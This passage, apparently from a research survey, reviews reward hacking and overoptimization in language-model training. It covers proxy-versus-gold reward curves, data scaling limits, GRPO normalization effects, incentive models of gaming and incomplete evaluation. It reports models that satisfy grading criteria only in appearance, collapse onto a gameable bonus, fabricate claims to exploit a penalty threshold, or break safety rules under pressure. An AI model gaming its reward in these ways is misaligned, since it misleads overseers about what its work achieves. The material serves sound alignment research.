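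When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had overtaken it, with a rating of 542. Ratings in other runs barely fell. The six runs with the highest gold ratings all peaked at step 420 or later, near the end of the measurements. In a separate test, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

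A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories predicted these curves poorly. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than immediate judges of the same size, but the immediate judges led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. This can happen because training changes which stories the judge has to compare. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the difference may not come from the reasoning.

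Policy size made more difference for Raychev and colleagues than for Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, but the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. With an immediate judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. The comparison is loose because Raychev and colleagues locate the peaks by training step, while Gao and colleagues use KL divergence.

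Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that true reward rose and then fell when the training reward was a checklist. A weaker language model produced the proxy score by deciding which criteria each answer met. A stronger one produced the gold score by grading answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions reached a gold score of 31.2% near step 240. Its gold score then declined, while its proxy score on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

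The same pattern appeared with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gold score was 3 to 5 points below its peak on the medical questions and 16 to 22 points below on the science questions. The highest of about thirty noisy measurements tends to overstate the real peak, which makes the medical declines less certain, but the science declines are too large for this to explain.

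A constant error in either judge can't produce these curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n with it never lowers the true reward. A gold judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers its whole curve without changing its shape. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could change as the policy changes.

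Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, with several reward models, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, so the fall can't come from a flawed gold judge.

### How much optimization preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model and tested it. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The designers have M comparisons, each showing which of two responses is better, and can let the policy move up to K nats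 from the base policy. However they use the data, the average true reward can exceed the base policy's by at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Both limits follow the same pattern as the best of N independent normal draws, which on average is about σ · √(2 · log N) above the mean when N is large. A budget of K nats allows about as much improvement as picking the best of exp(K) draws, or about σ · √(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only about 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt. The designers can expect only the average reward from any other response, so they can do no better than picking the best of about 2pM responses.

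Increasing the KL divergence K helps only until K reaches about log(2pM). Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only 2.3 nats. The limit on the gain grows even more slowly, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the limit would require raising 2pM to roughly its fourth power.

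The limit levels off as K increases but doesn't fall. Aouad and colleagues show that an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, comes within a constant factor of the limit if the designers choose the comparisons well. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the average true reward, because responses outside the data get only an average score. A trained reward model can mistakenly give an unfamiliar response a very high score, which allows the true reward to fall.

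Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used it to choose the best of n responses, with n up to 8,192, to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. They repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, and with reweighting by exp(s · R̂) instead of best-of-n.

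The table gives the share of the variation in peak gold reward (R²) that each formula explains in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
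| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data, but the evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M is weaker. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the difference was not significant for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range. If we make them agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They would diverge more with another thousandfold increase in data, for which √(log M) predicts a further gain 0.85 times as large as the one already observed and log M predicts one 1.11 times as large.

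These fits concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the prediction that its position moves with log(pM). The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They did not test human preferences, or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Random rewards in small decision problems

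In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in problems small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly. They generated grids, trees and random networks of states, each with its own rules for how actions change the state. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and used one as the true reward. They then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. In one version of the experiment, the agent also earned a bonus for acting randomly, which works like a KL penalty with a uniformly random base policy. Reducing the bonus increased the optimization pressure.

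The experiment produced 30,400 curves, each for one proxy in one problem. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, counting even very small falls.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in true reward geometrically. As in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, every reward function increases at a constant rate in one direction through the space of a policy's action frequencies. The frequencies that a policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. An optimizer that always takes the steepest route up the proxy moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then continues along the face. The true reward rises along the first stretch if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, but it may fall once the route turns onto a face.

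For example, a robot might divide its day between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the hall and standing idle. A full day in the kitchen earns 1 point of proxy reward and a full day in the hall earns 2, but the true rewards, based on what the owner values, are 3 and 1. The two reward functions are 45 degrees apart. The robot starts by spending 20% of its time in each room, for a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.8. It then follows the steepest increase in proxy reward, adding two minutes in the hall for every minute it adds in the kitchen. When it runs out of idle time, it is spending 40% of the day in the kitchen and 60% in the hall, for a proxy reward of 1.6 and a true reward of 1.8. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from the kitchen to the hall. By the time it cleans only the hall, the proxy reward has risen to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

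If the owner valued the hall at 4 instead of 1, the true reward would also rise along the second stretch. So reaching a face can lead to a fall in true reward, but doesn't always. The risk grows as optimization continues, because each new turn takes the route further from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. The risk is smaller when the proxy is close to the true reward.

In follow-up experiments, true reward fell further and earlier when the proxy was more distant from it, but this distance explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. Falls were also larger when the agent gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no detectable difference.

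Since the rewards were random, nobody had designed loopholes into these problems, and the proxies were simple mixtures with no learned errors. The experiment therefore shows that limits on what an agent can do are enough to make the true reward fall. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the figure of 19.3% depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards and which problems they generated. Designers also try to match the true reward in familiar situations rather than choosing proxies at random, and their mistakes may be concentrated in situations they didn't foresee. In addition, a trained language model starts from far more competent behaviour than a random policy.

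### True reward and the gaming rate

True reward commonly rises and then falls in these experiments, but the theory doesn't require this pattern. With a good enough proxy, the covariance of true and proxy reward may never turn negative, or may do so only under stronger optimization than an experiment applies. Runs in which true reward peaks at the last measurement, such as the best ones in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, fit either explanation.

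These studies measure true reward, not the gaming rate, and the two can start to rise or fall at different points. Suppose 75% of the base policy's outputs are failures that score 0, 24% are honest solutions that score 1, and 1% are hacks that score 2. Only the honest solutions have any true reward. As s increases, the share of honest solutions climbs from 24% to a peak of 58% near s = 2.2 and then falls. Stopping at that peak would maximize true reward, but the gaming rate would already have risen from 1% to 21%.

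The true reward can also fall while the gaming rate stays the same. If every output is already a hack, stronger optimization may replace mild hacks with more harmful ones that score higher.

Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring gaming directly, because they also track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. Late in training, this share was about 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. It includes ordinary errors by the training judge and criteria that the model learned to satisfy only in appearance.

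Raychev and colleagues found that a policy can earn a high gold rating while writing repetitive stories. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's peak began with the same line. A different language model compared stories from policies at their peaks and preferred the stories from policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, although the gold judge had rated these policies clearly higher. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to expect other readers to share the gold judge's preference.

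## Does a larger reward make an agent game more?

Designers can also increase the optimization pressure on an agent by making its reward larger. Whether this leads to more gaming depends on what else the agent's objective contains and on whether the whole reward grows or only one part of it.

### Scaling the whole reward

If the objective contains only the proxy reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the best policy, because it never changes which of two policies has the higher average reward. An agent following that policy will therefore game just as much when every reward is 100 times larger.

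If the objective also contains a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, multiplying the reward by c raises the optimization strength from s to c · s, as the formula for π_s shows. The same is true if the objective contains a fixed entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly.

A larger reward then raises the gaming rate only while gamed outputs score higher on average than the other outputs. In the earlier example where most attempts fail, hacks outnumber honest solutions nine to one. Quadrupling the reward at s = 1 in that example raises the gaming rate from 21% to 77% if hacks and honest solutions score the same. If honest solutions score twice as much as hacks, it lowers the rate from 20% to 14%.

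### How training algorithms change the effect

Basic policy gradient training changes the model in proportion to the reward, so making the reward ten times larger acts like making the learning rate ten times larger, and a run of fixed length moves further from π0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training is sensitive to the size of the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. Very large advantages make the updates too aggressive, and tiny ones make them vanish. Many implementations therefore normalize the advantages.

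Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (R̂_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the rewards by c multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by c, so the scale cancels. If the KL penalty is a separate term, as it usually is in GRPO, the size of the reward no longer matters even relative to the penalty. An algorithm that subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing keeps the ratio between them, so the size still matters.

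Normalization replaces the designer's scale with one that depends on how much the rewards vary. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation works like a step size that adapts to each prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half of the attempts pass and about 0.1 if 1% pass, so the advantages of a pass and a failure differ by 2 in the first case and about 10 in the second. If the rare passes on a hard prompt are hacks, normalization amplifies the push towards them five times as much as it would if half of the attempts passed.

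Normalization can also make a tiny part of the reward dominate. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. The agent also predicted features of its next observation and received a reward of λ times the change in its accuracy from one step to the next. These prediction rewards could total at most λ per episode, and λ was 0.1 or less. But when every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions, and normalization scales these small differences up to the usual size.

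Wang tried weights of λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The largest normalized advantages were between 7 and 9 each time, and success ended at 1%, 0% and 1%. In collapsed runs, the agents predicted almost perfectly and stopped solving the tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward. Making a gameable bonus smaller may therefore not make it safer under GRPO.

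Fixed thresholds can make the scale of rewards matter again. Suppose an honest solution scores 3, a hack scores 6, and the designer caps rewards at 5. The hack then earns 5, which is 2 more than the honest solution. If all scores double before the cap applies, both earn 5, so the larger reward weakens the incentive to game in this case.

The learning rate can also matter more than the size of an entropy bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using such a bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all of them quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus.

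### A larger prize with the same penalty

A designer who raises the stakes often raises only one part of the reward, such as the prize for passing a test. Let P be the prize and F the penalty for getting caught gaming. Suppose gaming earns the prize with probability a and leads to the penalty with probability q, while honest work earns the prize with probability h and takes extra effort worth e. The gain from gaming instead of working honestly is

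(a − h) · P − q · F + e.

The agent prefers gaming when this gain is positive. If gaming is more likely than honest work to earn the prize, the gain rises with the prize P, a property called increasing differences. A large enough prize then makes gaming the better choice, as long as F and e stay fixed. If honest work is more likely to earn the prize, a larger prize favours honest work.

For example, let a = 0.9, h = 0.5, q = 0.1 and e = 0. The table shows the value of each option. The last column gives the gaming rate under the penalized training objective at s = 1, if the base policy chooses each option half the time.

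| Prize P | Penalty F | Gaming | Honest work | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.6 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 100 | 8 | 10 | 12% |

Raising only the prize, from 4 to 10, makes gaming the better option. Honest work remains better if the prize and the penalty both increase fivefold, from 4 to 20 and from 20 to 100. An agent that always picks the best option then behaves as it did before. The penalized policy, which mixes the two options, games less because the difference between their values is five times larger.

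Higher stakes can reduce gaming when honest work takes more effort, even for an agent that always picks the best option. Suppose the extra effort is equivalent to losing 1 unit of reward. At a prize of 4 and a penalty of 20, gaming is then ahead by 0.6. Multiplying the prize and penalty by k, with effort unchanged, makes the gain from gaming 1 − 0.4k, which turns negative once k exceeds 2.5. The agent games only to save effort, and that saving stays fixed while the expected loss in reward grows with k.

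In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) compared penalties of 0 and 2 for covering dirt with a rug. A simulated robot could cover dirt or deliver it to a bin, and its sensor credited it with one more clean cell in both cases. At a penalty of 2, the penalty for covering a patch of dirt is larger than the credit. If the credit rose to 3 and the penalty stayed at 2, the robot would again gain reward by covering dirt.

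Both robots ended with the same sensor score, 23 out of 24. The robot trained without the penalty covered two patches and delivered none, while the penalized robot covered none and delivered two. But the penalized robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, with demonstrations of honest delivery making up half of each training batch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the extra training and the demonstrations.

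A penalty can also leave some gaming unpunished, however large the reward. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies simulated sellers who lose reputation only when their complaint rate exceeds a threshold τ, set somewhat above p₀, the rate at which honest sellers receive mistaken complaints. If fabricated claims draw complaints at the higher rate p₁, a seller who fabricates a share f of its claims has a complaint rate of p₀ + f · (p₁ − p₀). It can therefore fabricate a share of up to (τ − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀) without penalty. But a language model instructed to exploit this allowance misjudged it and fabricated 47 to 77% of the time, which ruined its reputation.

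### Higher stakes make scores less informative

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how higher stakes affect a score that many people try to influence. Its agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise their action above that level. As the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

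Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works through a version with simple formulas. An observer wants to know an agent's natural action η, such as the true relevance of a website, but sees only an action x that the agent can inflate. The observer gives the agent a rating of β · x plus a constant (β here is the weight on the action, not the KL coefficient). An agent with gaming ability γ chooses x to maximize

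m · γ · (rating) − (x − η)²/2,

where m measures the stakes. Inflating x by one more unit adds m · γ · β to the agent's benefit, and its marginal cost equals the amount of inflation so far. The agent therefore inflates its action by m · β · γ. For a fixed positive weight β and positive γ, gaming rises in proportion to the stakes.

If natural actions and gaming ability are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, x explains a share 1/(1 + m²β²) of the variation in natural actions (its R²). The result depends on whether the observer reacts to the gaming. In the table, the observer either keeps the weight at 1, which would be right if nobody gamed, or re-estimates the weight until it fits the behaviour it causes.

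| Stakes m | Gaming, weight fixed at 1 | R² | Re-estimated weight | Gaming | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

When the stakes rise tenfold, gaming per unit of gaming ability also rises tenfold if the observer gives the score a fixed weight. If the observer re-estimates the weight, gaming rises only about threefold, because the observer relies less on the score as agents inflate it more. A reward model that stays frozen during training is closer to the fixed-weight case.

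Frankel and Kartik show that the observer does even better by committing to a weight below the re-estimated one. At m = 1, the best weight is 0.59 instead of 0.68, which lowers the average squared error from 0.32 to 0.29. After the agents respond, a higher weight would fit the data better, so the observer has to resist raising it.

A score loses information only if agents differ in gaming ability. If they all have the same ability, they inflate their scores by the same amount, and the observer can subtract it. Higher stakes can therefore increase gaming without making a score less useful for ranking agents. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to several features and finds that agents distort each one in proportion to their ability to distort it.

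The model also assumes that gaming produces nothing of value and that the observer cares only about natural actions. But a college might also value the skill of preparing for a test because it helps students in later courses. An observer who cares enough about gaming ability can learn more when the stakes are higher.

### Experiments on reward size

Reward size has been tested less than the other two kinds of pressure, optimization strength and capability. A direct test would multiply the whole proxy reward by a different constant in each run, keep everything else fixed, and measure the gaming rate.

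Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-2B against a learned reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Their version of PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing advantages, so the size of the reward should matter. As a stand-in for true reward, they used how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the base policy's.

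Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which is equivalent to dividing the reward by ten, lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. A lower cap on the reward had a similar effect. The researchers also kept the coefficient at 0.005 and transformed the reward in several ways. After one pass through the data, the win rates, adjusted for answer length, were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
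|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardized (minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) | 0.03% |
| Min-max (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

Standardizing and min-max rescaling both subtract one number from the reward and divide by another, so neither changes the ranking of outputs at any one time. But over thousands of roughly normal scores, the range is about seven or eight times the standard deviation, so relative to the penalty, the min-max reward is smaller than the standardized reward by that factor. The large difference in win rate is therefore what we would expect if a larger reward increases overoptimization.

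Both methods update their statistics during training, which confounds the comparison. Fu and colleagues also offer a different explanation, that large rewards destabilize the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward. The smaller reward doesn't seem to remove the problem either. At a KL coefficient of 0.005, gaining a tenth of the min-max range still offsets the penalty for 20 nats of KL divergence, and the win rate fell during a second pass through the data.

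The choice of reward mattered less under GRPO, which has no critic and cancels out the reward's scale. With the original reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% late in GRPO training, while with the sigmoid reward it ended near 62%. Rescaling alone would have had no effect, so this benefit must come from the sigmoid's shape, which compresses differences among the highest scores.

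Making the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty does not always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that larger KL coefficients kept a 1-billion-parameter model closer to its base policy but limited its exploration. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had lowered the hacks' share of accepted answers to about 10 percentage points below the base model's. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 returned the share to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In a case like this, a larger reward relative to the penalty would mean less gaming.

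### Stakes described in a prompt

Telling a trained model that the stakes are higher differs from training it with a larger reward, because it changes only the model's input. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers multiply all payoffs by the same constant. This doesn't change the best responses, so any change in play is a departure from simple maximization.

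*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found such a departure in choices about risk. The researchers scored the consistency of the language model Qwen's choices, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain them all. The score fell from 0.932 when the stakes were 10 times the original to 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. The experiment did not measure gaming, but its results suggest that theorems about maximizers may predict models' responses less well when the stated stakes are large.

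The prompt's wording also affects behavior. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), simulated shoppers still usually returned their carts when the prompt mentioned that they had a child, but did so less often when it mentioned a "five-month old child", even though the payoffs were the same.

Stated penalties deter an agent only if avoiding them is part of what it pursues. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as something to avoid. A larger F in the earlier inequality would not have deterred it.

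*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports that language model agents break safety rules more often under pressure. But the pressure it studies combines urgency and high stakes with scarce resources, failing tools and tasks that can't be completed within the rules, such as a trip that requires a flight when the rules forbid flying. Any of these could have caused the increase in violations, so the result doesn't show how agents respond to higher stakes alone.

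## Does gaming grow when agents get more resources and more tools?

Giving an agent a larger budget or more tools can increase or reduce gaming. Designers can rarely measure everything they want from an agent, so an agent with limited time or computing power has to divide its effort between work that raises its score and work that doesn't. Economists call this the multitask problem. Their model implies that effort shifts towards measured work when the score matters more to the agent. It doesn't support the claim, made by some researchers, that gaming must increase as agents get more tools.

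### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Factory workers paid per item may likewise produce more items of lower quality, or take poor care of shared machines.

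Neglecting unmeasured work is different from faking results, because the measured work still has value. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case of faking: a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating. In their multitask models, though, all effort produces something useful, and the harm comes from how agents divide it among tasks.

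In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and its pay rises linearly with its measured results. If more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly, the tasks are substitutes, and a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If more effort on one makes effort on the other less costly, the tasks are complements. The agent's objective is then supermodular, so by Topkis's theorem a larger reward for the measured task never reduces effort on either.

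Suppose each extra unit of measured work leads the agent to do d units less of unmeasured work, and the employer values the two kinds of work at b₁ and b₂ per unit. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of measured work is b₁ − d · b₂. With b₁ = 3, b₂ = 4 and d = 1/2, the best reward is 1, a third of what the work is worth. If b₂ is 6 instead, the best reward is zero.

Another of their examples is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. For a fixed wage, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all effort into speed, so a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result assumes the agent does useful work without a bonus,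 as a language model may before reinforcement learning.

### Optimizing an incomplete list of goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimizing an incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A robot optimizes a proxy that covers only J of them, with J less than L. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

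If the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

The harm from optimizing an incomplete proxy depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommender system value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and zero of the others, for a total of about 14.1. This is worse than starting with 4.5 of each attribute, a total of 18, but better than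 starting with 2 of each, a total of 8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any proxy can drive utility below any level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one attribute outside the proxy has a low enough minimum. They also show that without compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy.

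Compactness typically comes from diminishing returns. For example, suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most 0, and people's utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y). If the proxy rewards only x, the robot pushes y to its minimum to raise x. Starting from x = y = 0, utility drops from −2 to −3.1 if the minimum of y is −1, to −148 if it is −5, and to about −22,000 if it is −10. If utility were x + y, trading y for x would leave it at 0.

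More resources do not make the outcome worse in the recommender example. If the squares can add up to 400 instead of 100, the best total doubles to 40 and the robot's total doubles to 28.3, so the robot still falls 29% short of the best. The theorem is about optimizing for longer with the same resources and describes only the end of the process. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the example, utility rises before it falls.

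### Effort when the evaluation is incomplete

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask problem to AI agents. Their basic result uses four axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
- The evaluation has only K dimensions, with K less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, B.

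Effort e_i on dimension i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns. The designers value each unit of this quality at w_i, and the evaluation rewards it at r_i if it measures that dimension. The agent divides its budget as if each dimension had the effective weight

λ · r_i + (1 − λ) · w_i if the evaluation measures it, and

(1 − λ) · w_i if it does not.

The evaluation weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designers' own goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

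Under Wang and Huang's reallocation lemma, when the weights change, the agent puts no more effort than before into the dimension whose weight grows by the smallest factor or shrinks the most. At the best allocation, an extra unit of effort is worth the same on every dimension. If the agent put more effort into this dimension, diminishing returns would make an extra unit there worth less than the change in weight alone implies. The other dimensions' weights grew by at least as much, so the agent would have to put more effort into them too before an extra unit was worth equally little there, and the total would exceed the budget.

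The agent's effective weights are the designers' weights with the weight on each unmeasured dimension multiplied by 1 − λ and the weight on each measured dimension multiplied by a larger factor. Proposition 1 therefore follows from the lemma. The agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designers would choose, and the true value of its work is lower than it would be under their allocation.

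The loss is certain only if returns are steep enough near zero effort that the designers would want some effort on every dimension. Otherwise they might want all of it on one measured dimension, and the agent would put it there without any loss.

The axiom about evaluation also needs a stricter reading than its wording suggests. A single score that adds up all N dimensions with the right weights has K = 1, yet maximizing it gives the ideal allocation. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that an agent with a single score can optimize in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is right. The loss comes from leaving dimensions out of the score or weighting them wrongly, not from combining them into one number.

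Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation measures only one of them and rewards it at its true value, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent does best when an extra unit of effort is worth the same to it on both dimensions, so its effort on each is proportional to the square of that dimension's effective weight. At λ = 0.5 the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured dimension and 20% on the other. At λ = 0.8 the weights are 1 and 0.2, and the split is 96% to 4%. Compared with the ideal even split, the true value is 5.1% lower in the first case and 17% lower in the second.

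The distortion never shrinks as λ increases, whatever the returns to effort. The agent maximizes λ times the proxy reward plus 1 − λ times the true reward. Dividing by 1 − λ gives s · R̂ − C, where s = λ/(1 − λ) and the cost C is the negative of the true reward. A larger λ therefore never lowers the proxy reward or raises the true reward, by the revealed-preference lemma, and never raises effort on the unmeasured dimensions, by the reallocation lemma.

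### A larger budget

With square-root returns, the 80/20 split doesn't depend on the budget B, so an agent with a hundred times the resources neglects unmeasured work to the same degree. Proposition 1 therefore shows distortion at every budget, but it doesn't show that distortion grows with the budget.

With other returns to effort, a larger budget can change the split in either direction. The table shows the share of effort that goes to the unmeasured dimension at λ = 0.5. The ideal share is 50% in every case.

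| Quality from effort e | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √e | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| log(1 + e) | 0% | 30% | 33% |
| 2√e + e | 10% | 4% | 0.7% |

How an agent divides additional effort between measured and other work depends on the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of measured effort drops when that effort rises by 1%. If measured work is worth log(1 + e), where e is effort, this percentage grows with effort, so returns diminish sharply and the agent turns to other work. If it is worth 2√e + e, the percentage shrinks towards zero, so each extra unit is worth almost as much as the last and nearly all the additional effort goes to measured work. A coding agent that can pass each visible test only once is closer to the logarithm, while a writing agent whose grader rewards length without limit is closer to 2√e + e.

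Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

### Tools and the coverage of the evaluation

Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that an agent with T tools has at least T + α · T(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is a positive constant. The agent can use each tool well or badly, and can combine pairs of tools well or badly. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of T. If evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget, and the budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions evaluated goes to zero as T grows. For example, with α = 1 and five measured dimensions per tool, coverage is 91% with 10 tools, 9.9% with 100 and 1% with 1,000.

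This argument is valid if the axiom holds, but α may not stay constant. In a collection of 1,000 tools, most pairs may never be used in the same task. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to T, and an evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

Wang and Huang conclude from the falling coverage that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. They write in the abstract that the severity of hacking increases "without bound". Their proof relies on distortion rising with the unmeasured share of dimensions, for which they cite Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 compares an agent with the ideal at one level of coverage and doesn't compare different levels.

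We can check the missing step with square-root returns and equally valuable dimensions (w_i = 1). Write v_i for the effective weights. Effort is proportional to v_i², so the true value as a share of the ideal is

(sum of v_i) / √(N · sum of v_i²).

Suppose the evaluation measures five dimensions, λ = 0.5, and the reward for each measured dimension stays at 1. The effective weights are 1 for measured dimensions and 0.5 for the others. With 100 dimensions, the weights add up to 5 + 47.5 = 52.5 and their squares to 5 + 23.75 = 28.75. The agent achieves 52.5/√2,875 = 97.9% of the ideal, a loss of 2.1%.

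Now suppose the rewards always add up to N, so they concentrate on the five measured dimensions. With 100 dimensions, each measured one has a reward of 20 and an effective weight of 10.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 575, so the agent achieves 100/√57,500 = 41.7% of the ideal, a loss of 58%.

| Dimensions N | Effort on the five, reward of 1 each | Loss | Effort on the five, rewards adding up to N | Loss |
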